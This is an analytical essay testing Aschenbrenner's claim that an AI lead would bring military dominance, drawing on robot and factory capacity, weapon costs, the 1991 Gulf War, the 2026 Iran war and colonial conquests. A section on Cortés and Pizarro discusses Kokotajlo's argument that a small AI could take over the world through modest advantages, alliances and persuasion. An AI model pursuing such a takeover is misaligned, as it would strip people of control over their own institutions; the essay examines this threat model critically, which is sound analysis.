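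Binder also says that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the output. This is a large advantage, but it has a precedent. In 1944 the United States built about 3.4 times as many aircraft as Japan, and the war still lasted until August 1945. The advantage would be far larger in the third stage, where an economy that doubled every month would grow almost 17-million-fold in two years. The evidence for this stage is mostly an analogy with living cells, along with the fall in production costs as producers gain experience. Cells copy themselves quickly, but they make more cells, and nobody knows how to make rocket motors with anything similar. The third stage therefore assumes that such production is possible, as well as that it would be fast.

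### Factories and robots in late 2026

Binder notes that robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. But a robot economy would need machinists and maintenance crews, who deal with many more unexpected problems.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. He is probably right that control has been the main difficulty. But Denain and Rivière estimate that there were only about 16,000 new humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, though most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The world's supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would limit production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Suppliers can expand, and Denain and Rivière think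 the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped.

Three million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 12 million people working 40-hour weeks, which is close to the whole American manufacturing workforce. Robots could therefore become numerous enough to matter, probably in the early 2030s, but only if each one were as capable as a person.

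Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière expect six to nine months for an urgent robot factory in China. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes two years or more, while converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Drones are easier because they can be made in workshops, as Ukrainians did at first. Large solid rocket motors are harder because their plants handle explosives and need space between buildings.

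Raw materials limit the production of particular weapons more than they limit total output. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so more expensive ore hardly slows growth. But a country that lacks one rare metal can't replace it with more of the others, and a new mine commonly takes more than a decade to open, partly because of permits that a government in a race could waive. Binder's yearly doubling also requires a country to keep importing the parts it doesn't make or to build those industries first.

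### Cheaper weapons without robots

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a path to fielded forces that does not depend on robots. Pimpale argues that aerospace is largely office work, which AI could automate by the mid-2030s. Costs would then fall by an order of magnitude, and the leader could afford many more satellites and interceptors than it can now. Cheaper interceptors would also improve the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon.

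His evidence is the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Engineers, with some hardware and testing |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, law, contracts |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Assembly, materials, parts, some engineering |

If AI did all the research, development, sales and administration for free, the company would still spend 31–51% of what it spends now, so its costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold saving would also require the cost of revenues to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

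Pimpale answers that suppliers employ engineers too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost a few thousand. If the cost of revenues is 40% of spending, half of that goes on bought components, and these become ten times cheaper, the company's total spending falls to 22% of the original, a reduction of about 4.5 times. A tenfold reduction would require cheaper raw materials and manual work, which robots would help provide.

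A bigger problem is that research and development is mostly a fixed cost. A company that designs a rocket and launches it a few times has to recover the design cost from a few customers, and Pimpale notes that the star tracker is expensive for the same reason. A company that makes a million interceptors spreads the cost over all of them. Automating engineers would therefore save the most per weapon when production is small. It would save much less at the scale Aschenbrenner has in mind, because mass production would already have removed most of the design cost from each missile.

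Defence companies may have more to save than commercial ones, since they pay for security clearances and extra paperwork. A PAC-3 MSE costs roughly $4 million, so a million of them would cost $4 trillion. A tenfold saving would cut this to $400 billion, which the United States could afford, and a threefold saving to $1.3 trillion, almost its whole proposed defence budget. Pimpale's estimate therefore matters a great deal if money is the obstacle. But the contract the US Army signed in July 2026 for up to $58.6 billion of these missiles runs until fiscal 2032 (Army Times, 2026), and lower prices would not get the factories built sooner. In a longer post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that it would take two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability. Most of that range is longer than the lead Aschenbrenner describes.

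### China's factories

Even if China stayed behind in AI, it might compensate with more factories. Its manufacturing output, measured in dollars, is more than one and a half times America's, and the difference is much larger in some heavy industries. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, compared with about 80 million in the United States.

Binder's doubling time gives a rough idea of how much of an AI lead this would offset. If the American economy doubled every year from the first day of its lead and China's stood still, the United States would match China's total manufacturing after about eight months but its steel output only after more than three and a half years. With a realistic slow start, both would take longer. China would also be expanding, and it builds factories two or three times as fast and has suppliers that already make the parts. Davidson and MacAskill discuss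 whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage here, and whether such a state could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial one.

China's advantage is greatest in weapons that both sides can design, such as small drones. Russia depends on Chinese parts and America has difficulty doing without them, which suggests that China could make more of these drones than anyone else for several years. It could also stop exporting magnets and motors as soon as it believed the American lead was dangerous. An American superintelligence might design motors that need no rare earths, but someone would still have to build the plants to make them.

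The manufacturing advantage is much smaller against a weapon that China can't copy or counter. Ten million drones are of little use if the other side can cheaply jam them or shoot them all down. China's factories would therefore do most to offset an American lead in its first years, before the United States had many weapons of a truly new kind. Aschenbrenner expects the lead to be decisive in those same years.

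### What a military can absorb

Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation. He was describing a delay that begins after delivery. The Pentagon's drones are a small example. Roblin reports that by late August 2026 the order tracker still listed all the drones delivered by three of the companies as awaiting inspection, though he couldn't tell whether faulty parts or bureaucracy was responsible.

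An army also has to know how to fight with its weapons. In May 1940 France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. Germany concentrated its tanks in divisions with radios and close air support, and France asked for an armistice within six weeks of the German attack.

Commanders would have less time to learn how to use new weapons if a century of technological progress were compressed into years, as Aschenbrenner describes. If crews need six months to learn a weapon that becomes obsolete after two years, they spend a quarter of its useful life in training. Officers would have to work out tactics for each generation of weapons while the next was arriving, and an army that handed out new equipment too quickly could become weaker for a while.

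Superintelligence could remove much of this delay by running the weapons itself. Software can be copied instantly, so a million autonomous drones could share the same training, and AI could work out tactics in simulation before the first drone left the factory. Fuel, spare parts and transport would still need organising, but AI would be good at that too. Political leaders would have to let machines choose targets on a scale no government has yet allowed, within a year or two of building them. A government afraid of losing the race might agree, but it would then rely on weapons its officers had hardly used, controlled by a system whose reliability Aschenbrenner considers an unsolved problem.

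## What the 1991 Gulf War shows about technological superiority

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the Gulf War to argue that a large technology gap decides a conventional war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in early 1991. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and at least as numerous as its attackers, but that the coalition crushed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. He attributes the victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors, tank sights, fighters and reconnaissance.

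Some of his figures are sound, but the one about numbers is not. The table compares them with those in *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), the best-known scholarly study of why the coalition lost so few soldiers.

| | Aschenbrenner | Biddle |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Coalition barely matched Iraq | 795,000 coalition; probably 200,000–220,000 Iraqi when the ground war began |
| Coalition dead | 292 | 240 |
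| Coalition tanks lost | 31 | 15 |
| Iraqi tanks lost | Over 3,000 | About 1,850 before the ground war, and up to 1,350 more to one American corps |

The differences between estimates of coalition losses hardly matter, and the higher figures probably include accidents and friendly fire. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead. The Defense Intelligence Agency at first roughly estimated 100,000, plus or minus 50 percent, and some later analysts put the number below 10,000, so Aschenbrenner's 20,000 to 50,000 is a reasonable middle estimate.

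The troop numbers matter much more. Within days of the ceasefire, Grant (1991) described the two armies as "of equal size", and Aschenbrenner repeats this. During the war, the American command thought Iraq had 547,000 soldiers in the area. The US Air Force's official survey later reduced this to 200,000–220,000, and a congressional committee estimated only 183,000. On the survey's figures, the coalition had nearly four times as many people as Iraq, although the coalition total includes air and naval crews. Aschenbrenner notes that an attacker normally needs three to five times the defender's strength against entrenched troops, which is roughly what the coalition had across the theatre as a whole.

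He also leaves out the more than five weeks of coalition bombing that came before the ground war. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) counts about 40,000 American strike missions in the 43-day campaign, with a daily bomb tonnage 85% of the daily tonnage the United States dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. By the time the 100-hour ground war started, the Iraqis in the theatre had already lost about 48% of their tanks and nearly 60% of their artillery.

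### How the technology worked

Thermal sights detect heat, which lets a crew see through darkness, smoke and dust. In one battle in a sandstorm, they let American tanks find targets more than 1,600 metres farther away than Iraqi crews could see. The American M1A1 tank also had a stabilised gun that could fire accurately on the move, and ammunition that could destroy an Iraqi tank at 3,000 metres.

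Guided bombs steered themselves towards a target, often one an aircraft had marked with a laser, so a single bomb could do what had once taken dozens. The F-117 stealth aircraft reflected very little radar and could attack Baghdad before other aircraft had suppressed the air defences. Satellites and radar aircraft showed commanders where large Iraqi units were moving, but pilots had little confirmed success hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers.

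These technologies also helped each other in less obvious ways. Iraqi crews learned that aircraft aimed at vehicles, so they spent much of their time in nearby shelters. When American tanks attacked, some crews mistook the first explosions for another air raid and stayed under cover. The US Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles it destroyed were empty. Air power therefore made the ground attack much easier even where the bombs had missed.

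The "20–30 years" figure for the gap is doubtful. The next table compares the years when some of the main weapons entered service in the countries that developed them.

| Coalition weapon | Iraqi weapon | How much newer the coalition's was |
|---|---|---|
| M1A1 tank (1985) | T-55 tank (1958) | 27 years |
| M1A1 tank (1985) | T-72 tank (1973) | 12 years |
| M60A1 tank (1962) | T-72 tank (1973) | 11 years older |
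| F-15 fighter (1976) | MiG-29 fighter (1983) | 7 years older |

The dates are a crude measure, because the United States had upgraded its older weapons and the Soviet Union sold Iraq inferior versions of Soviet ones. Iraq also had nothing like the F-117. But a gap of 20 to 30 years existed only between the best coalition tanks and the oldest Iraqi ones. US Marines fought mainly in the M60A1, which lacked thermal sights and modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, both in number and as a share of the tanks they had.

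### Skill and technology together

Fewer than one coalition soldier in 3,000 died in the Gulf War. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, itself a one-sided victory. Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, set out to explain why the coalition's losses were so low.

Stephen Biddle argues that neither technology nor Iraqi weakness alone explains the coalition's low losses. Bombing wasn't enough, since it left about 2,000 Iraqi tanks, and crews in at least 600 of them fought back. If ground technology were the explanation, the Marines should have suffered much heavier losses than the Army, because most of their tanks were older. Israel was also far more skilled than its enemies in 1967, so its losses should have been similarly low if poor Iraqi skill were a sufficient explanation.

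His explanation is that advanced weapons make mistakes much more dangerous. A badly hidden tank is in far more danger from an enemy who can see and hit it at 3,000 metres than from one who can see only 500 metres. A well-hidden tank is not much worse off against the better weapon, because thermal sights don't work through earth. Technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, but changes the outcome much less when both sides are skilled.

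The Battle of 73 Easting shows how this happened. On 26 February 1991, units of the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. One company-sized unit with nine M1A1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the battle, and their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

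The Iraqis were elite troops who outnumbered the attackers, fought back and even counterattacked. But they had heaped loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The heaps showed where every tank was on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through the sand. The Iraqis' forward observers gave no warning. A captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank beside him.

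### Refighting the battle by computer

Researchers had surveyed the battlefield, interviewed the participants and recorded what each vehicle did. IDA and the US Army could therefore simulate the battle and change one thing at a time. The table gives Biddle's results for an American force of 68 armoured vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| All, as in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
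| All | None | Nearly 50 |
| All | No warning | 5 |
| All | Poor positions | About 2 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| All, but attacking in a straggling formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30, and the Americans lost over 70% of their force, although their equipment was unchanged. Well-hidden Iraqi tanks came up to fire only when the Americans were close enough to see without thermal sights, so the Americans lost their long-range advantage.

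In the simulation, correcting only one of the mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis. The simulation also assumed that they matched the Americans at everything else, including gunnery and maintenance, where the real Iraqis were poor. An army therefore has to be very good before its skill offsets the enemy's better weapons. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the more nearly perfect the defence has to be. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim more than anything else in Biddle's work, because there may be no human army good enough to withstand weapons designed by a superintelligence.

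The most striking result also depends on the assumption that the Iraqis dug sloping positions in which a tank could hide completely and then drive up to shoot. When the Army ran its own simulations with shallower holes that always left the turret exposed, the results looked much more like those for a defence that had corrected only one mistake.

Besides computer simulations, Biddle cites mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California. American units with M1A1s have fought hundreds of these battles against a highly practised opposing force that simulates T-72s, and the opposing force almost always wins. It knows the ground extremely well and fights there all year, so the exercises exaggerate the effect of skill, but they show that having the newer tank isn't enough to win.

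### The critics

Four analysts replied to Biddle in the journal *International Security*. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) sets out their arguments and answers them at length.

Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. He cited Burqan in Kuwait as proof that skill was sufficient, because Marines with old equipment repelled an Iraqi attack there without loss. His proof for technology was Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired on M1s at very short range and did little damage.

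Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is much easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and 11 hits from point-blank range, so the battle is weak evidence of what good gunners could have done. Even so, the T-72s destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour.

Biddle's argument about these two battles is stronger than Press's. But he objects that Press explains only why the war was one-sided, when the puzzle is why coalition losses were lower than in any earlier war of this kind. Press's question matters more for Aschenbrenner's claim, because a state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals by winning easily, even without record-low losses. Biddle agrees that Israel won a one-sided war in 1967 through superior skill alone, so an easy victory isn't good evidence of a technology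 gap.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave most of the credit to air power and "situation awareness", meaning that coalition commanders knew far better than the Iraqis what was happening. They argued that by the time the ground war began, bombing had blinded and pinned down the Iraqi army so thoroughly that the surviving units didn't matter. Some prisoners said the army would have had to withdraw after two or three more weeks of bombing. The fourth critic, Thomas Keaney, also stressed air power.

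Biddle replied that the supposedly blind and immobile Iraqis moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war had begun. He also argued that bombing couldn't explain why they didn't know how to dig in a tank, since they had fought almost as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

If Mahnken and Watts are right, the war supports Aschenbrenner more strongly, because AI should be extremely good at collecting and interpreting information. They also objected that a study of 1991 can't rule out a later revolution in warfare, which Biddle had already said himself. But in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts also uses the Gulf War to show that friction, the confusion and mishaps that disrupt every military plan, persists even for a side with modern information systems.

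### What the air weapons achieved

GAO spent years checking manufacturers' and the Pentagon's claims about the air campaign. Its *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the public version of a classified July 1996 report, found that air power had achieved many but not all of its aims, and that several major targets had suffered less damage than the Pentagon had told Congress. Many claims about the F-117, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were exaggerated, misleading or impossible to verify. For example, the Air Force had reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs hit their targets, but the auditors could support only 41–60%.

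The earlier summary infuriated supporters of the Air Force. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said the summary left the impression that stealth aircraft and guided munitions had performed no better than older, cheaper systems. It added that worse military advice was hard to imagine.

The audit is a good reason to doubt particular success rates, but it doesn't show that the coalition would have done as well without the new weapons. A hit rate of 41% was far higher than bomber crews achieved in the Second World War. But more than 90% of the bombs dropped in 1991 were unguided, so the war was a less complete test of precision weapons than Aschenbrenner's list suggests. The auditors also warned that unusual conditions limited the war's lessons. The coalition had months to assemble its forces at modern Saudi bases without interference, and then fought over open desert.

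### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq again in March 2003, with a much smaller ground force than in 1991, and took Baghdad in three weeks. Iraq had bought almost no new weapons since 1991, so the technological gap had widened, but sanctions and the earlier defeat had also weakened its army in other ways. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, destroying the Iraqi forces was far easier than suppressing the insurgency that followed.

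By then many American strategists had come to believe they could win largely from the air. According to *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, they kept this belief through the 1990s campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo, even though substantial local ground forces were also fighting.

The 2026 war on Iran is a more recent test. The United States and Israel bombed the country intensively from 28 February until a ceasefire on 8 April. On the first day they killed dozens of leaders, including the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In five weeks they destroyed Iran's air force, its air defences and nearly all of its navy except small speedboats, according to *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026). Many Iranian combat aircraft were American models from before the 1979 revolution, so the technological gap between the air forces was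 about forty years.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, an AI system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, a military that selects targets faster has less time to check whether its information about each one is out of date.

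The political results were much poorer than the military ones. One of the main aims was to bring down the Iranian regime, but it survived and took a harder line. In July, The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported that Khamenei's successor had vowed revenge. The US and Iran signed a 60-day truce on 17 June, but it held for little more than a week, according to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026). It expired on 17 August without a permanent agreement.

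After six months of war, Iran was still disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, and the future of its nuclear programme remained unsettled, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026). *After six months of war in Iran* (Scripps News, 2026) reported no way out in sight, although President Trump had repeatedly declared the war won. *Iran Update, September 9, 2026* (Bern, 2026) describes Iran attacking American naval forces more aggressively from early September. The United States has been reducing its troops in the region while indirect talks continue, according to *Iran War Updates* (CBS News).

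The first five weeks fit Aschenbrenner's argument well, as a state with far better technology quickly destroyed its opponent's conventional air and naval forces. But Iran's government didn't give in, and it kept enough missiles, drones and small boats to close a vital sea route at times. Raufoglu, in *6 Months Into The Iran War*, notes that Iran kept this leverage despite its military losses. Aschenbrenner could answer that billions of autonomous drones would find the launchers and boats too. He may be right, but the gap in this war was already wider than the one he considers sufficient, and it didn't produce the "complete dominance" he predicts.

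### From Iraq to a peer

China differs from the Iraq of 1991 in almost everything that made the war easy for the coalition. It has nuclear weapons, a huge arms industry and its own satellites. Iraq let the coalition build up its forces next door for more than five months, but China would probably attack American bases and ships during such a buildup.

Nobody knows how skilled China's forces are, because they last fought a major war in 1979. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mention the need for better personnel, but the main lesson they draw from the Gulf War is that the army, navy and air force must fight as a single force. Biddle's theory suggests that a moderate technology gap could be disastrous for China if it has neglected training, but might gain the United States rather little on the ground if it hasn't.

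Superintelligence could give a military autonomous weapons that wouldn't straggle on the way to a battle, as the simulated Americans did in the last case, and software that looks for enemy mistakes everywhere at once. But a rival with weaker AI could also correct many of its own mistakes, since the Iraqi failures at 73 Easting were in basic tasks like digging positions and sending radio messages.

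A technology gap of a century would decide a conventional war on almost any theory, including Biddle's. When Press accused him of ignoring relative technology, Biddle answered that he would not expect an Iraqi army with the weapons of 2091 to lose to Americans with those of 1991, however unskilled the Iraqis were. The Gulf War does not show whether a gap of 20 or 30 years would be enough against a competent enemy, because no such enemy took part.

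Before the Gulf War began, every published estimate of coalition casualties was too high by at least a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten. Experts could underestimate the next technological advantage just as badly, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner's argument. But these forecasts were wrong even though the United States had owned its weapons for years and had watched the Iraqi army fight for most of the 1980s. A government planning to attack a nuclear power with newly invented weapons would have even less evidence for predicting the outcome.

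## Colonial conquests and insurgencies as tests of extreme gaps

The Battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan on 2 September 1898, is the closest real battle to Aschenbrenner's image of a modern army facing a brigade with bayonets. Herbert Kitchener led about 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against roughly 50,000 men under the Khalifa, whose Islamic state had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. Kitchener's troops had breech-loading or magazine rifles, 44 field guns and 20 Maxims, the first fully automatic machine guns. Gunboats on the Nile carried more artillery and Maxims. Most of the Khalifa's men had swords and spears. Perhaps 15,000 had rifles, many of them old and badly maintained.

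The Khalifa attacked in daylight across an open plain, although some of his commanders had urged him to attack at night. Almost none of his men reached Kitchener's lines. About 11,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side. Of those 48, 21 belonged to a cavalry regiment that gave up its advantage in firepower by charging with lances at a hidden force.

The table compares Omdurman with three other colonial battles. All the figures are approximate.

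| Battle | Better-armed or more industrial side | Other side | Dead on the first side | Dead on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, January 1879 | 1,800 British, colonial and African troops | 20,000 Zulus | 1,300 | At least 1,000 |
| Ulundi, July 1879 | 5,000 British, colonial and African troops | 15,000 Zulus | A dozen | Over 1,000 |
| Adwa, March 1896 | 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops | 100,000 Ethiopians | 6,000 | At least 4,000 |
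| Omdurman, September 1898 | 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | 50,000 Sudanese | 48 | 11,000 |

At Isandlwana in January 1879, the British had modern rifles and the Zulus mostly had spears, but the British lost. Their commander, Lord Chelmsford, had left his camp unfortified and taken about half his column away to look for the Zulu army, which his scouts had missed. The troops he left behind spread out in a thin line, and the Zulus went round both ends of it. That night about 150 men at nearby Rorke's Drift, with the same rifle but behind walls of grain sacks and biscuit boxes, held off more than 3,000 Zulus. Less than six months later, at Ulundi, Chelmsford had much the same technological advantage as at Isandlwana, but this time he packed his men into a square with Gatling guns and won within an hour.

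Ethiopia had almost no industry, but it won at Adwa partly because Italy's lead in weapons was small. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's, and most of his army carried modern firearms. The Italian general also sent his brigades through the mountains at night with poor maps. One brigade ended up far ahead of the others, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately.

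These battles support step 4 of Aschenbrenner's argument, that a large enough gap decides a conventional war, as long as the stronger side fights competently and the weaker side can't close the gap by buying weapons. Competence mattered even in Sudan, where in 1883 the movement that later lost at Omdurman wiped out a badly led Egyptian army of about 10,000 men armed with modern rifles and artillery. Kitchener also needed two and a half years and a new railway across the desert to get his machine guns to the battlefield.

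### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests that Aschenbrenner cites involved a much smaller military gap than Omdurman. *Situational Awareness* uses them to illustrate a separate claim, that whoever controls superintelligence could overthrow the US government by hacking, persuading generals and voters, and paying somebody to make a bioweapon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, had already used the same conquerors in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that a small AI might take over the world with only modest advantages.

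Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

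Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the invaders' success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practice. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast. An AI might get the same advantage from greater intelligence.

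He also denies that he picked only the successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where a similar attempt could have failed. But Europeans also had serious failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico City eight years later. The Mapuche of Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for centuries. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so spices kept flowing through the Red Sea, and the Chinese navy beat the Portuguese twice in the 1520s.

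Historians usually give more weight to local allies, disease and civil war. Local allies are the strongest of these explanations because all three conquerors had them. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. Many of the native warriors came from cities that resented Aztec rule. Those cities needed Cortés to start the revolt, but he could not have besieged a city of 200,000 people without their warriors.

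The role of disease is harder to judge. When readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquistadors' success, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might require a time of chaos. He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. The order of events partly supports him. Cortés entered the capital and took the emperor hostage before smallpox reached it. But the inhabitants then drove him out with heavy losses, and he captured the city only after an epidemic had killed a large part of its population, including the next emperor. Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war. Albuquerque had no such help, but he took ports and didn't try to rule the empires behind them. Disease may therefore have been close to essential for conquering an empire, though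 not for gaining a foothold.

J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority between the late fifteenth and late eighteenth centuries. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, deference to strong Asian and African states, and control of seas that those states had mostly ignored. The conquerors were small expeditions and private companies that had to "go along to get along", as the New York Journal of Books review of the book puts it. Philip Hoffman takes the opposite view, that constant war between European states made them unusually good at military innovation, according to Book Marks' page on *Empires of the Weak*. Sharman's period ends a century before Omdurman, so his argument about early conquerors such as Albuquerque, even if correct, does not cast doubt on the advantage that the Maxim gun later provided.

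Better weapons kept the outnumbered Spaniards alive and made them worth having as allies, but most of the rest of their success came from politics. The conquests are therefore better evidence for Aschenbrenner's fears about persuasion than for his claims about weapons. They also depended on surprise. The Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because he did not know what the Spaniards had done in Mexico, whereas governments have been reading about superintelligence for years. Even after ambushing the emperor, the Spaniards took about forty years to secure control, and one rebel Inca ruler destroyed four columns of their reinforcements.

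### Why strong states lose small wars

Colonial armies won partly because their opponents chose to fight pitched battles. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack quotes the historian Edward Katzenbach's remark that native troops "saw fit to die, with glory, with honor, en masse, and in vain". By then France had lost Algeria and the United States had left Vietnam, although neither country's army had been destroyed.

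Mack explained these defeats by what each side had at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while for the stronger side the war competes with the government's other needs for money and soldiers. If victory doesn't come quickly, voters or rival politicians force the stronger side's leaders to give up. Mack argued from cases, above all Vietnam, and had no dataset.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objected that strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain, for example, fought two small Boer republics because it believed that the route to India depended on southern Africa. Arreguín-Toft proposed that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks the enemy's will, through guerrilla war or violence against civilians, which he calls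 barbarism. The stronger side should win quickly if both choose the same approach, while opposite approaches should prolong the war and favour the weaker side.

He tested this on wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least five times the other's material power. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result. The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which the two sides used matching approaches, and the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with matching approaches lasted 2.7 years on average, and wars with opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years.

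The weaker side has also won more often over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the rates in the second column below. The third column comes from his 2001 article. The last column shows the result of applying his overall win rates to each period's mix of strategies, to see how much of the trend his theory explains.

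| Period | Weaker side won | Opposite approaches | Weak wins predicted from strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 12% | 6% | 26% |
| 1850–99 | 21% | 10% | 28% |
| 1900–49 | 35% | 16% | 30% |
| 1950–99 | 51% | 22% | 33% |

Changes in strategy predict a rise of seven percentage points in the weaker side's win rate, but the actual rise was almost forty. Most of the trend must have other causes, such as nationalism, cheap modern rifles and help from rival great powers. Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which inflates the weaker side's win rate. The bigger problem for testing Aschenbrenner's claim is that the dataset measures material power by population and soldiers. It doesn't include technology, so the win rates can't show what happens as a technology gap grows.

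"Rage Against the Machines" (2009), by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, examined the role of technology in 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. States won about 80% of those before the First World War and about 40% of those after it, and Lyall and Wilson attributed much of the fall to mechanisation. Nineteenth-century soldiers walked through villages and got their food there, so they learned who lived in them. Soldiers who drive out from large bases and bring their own supplies learn much less, and then can't tell insurgents from their neighbours. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The division with more armoured vehicles did worse than the one that patrolled more on foot.

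Later work has complicated this. Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines?* (2023) found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, although mechanised forces should kill more civilians by mistake if they have poorer information. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes two studies that used the rotation of American and British units through Iraq as a test. They suggest that how commanders use their troops matters as well as how many vehicles the troops have. Mechanisation also spread during the same decades as nationalism and decolonisation, so their effects are hard to separate.

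### Vietnam and Afghanistan

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies had 53 times North Vietnam's material power. American troops nearly always beat large North Vietnamese units in open battle. The North responded by fighting at very close range, where the Americans couldn't use artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men, and by putting more effort into guerrilla war. American firepower then killed many villagers, which helped the guerrillas recruit.

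Bombing didn't break the North's will either. The historian Carter Malkasian notes that American aircraft dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than the Allies had dropped on Germany. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, concluded in 1967 that reaching the North's breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. Guerrilla war outlasted the American combat troops, who left in 1973, but a conventional invasion ended the war two years later, when a North Vietnamese army with tanks captured Saigon.

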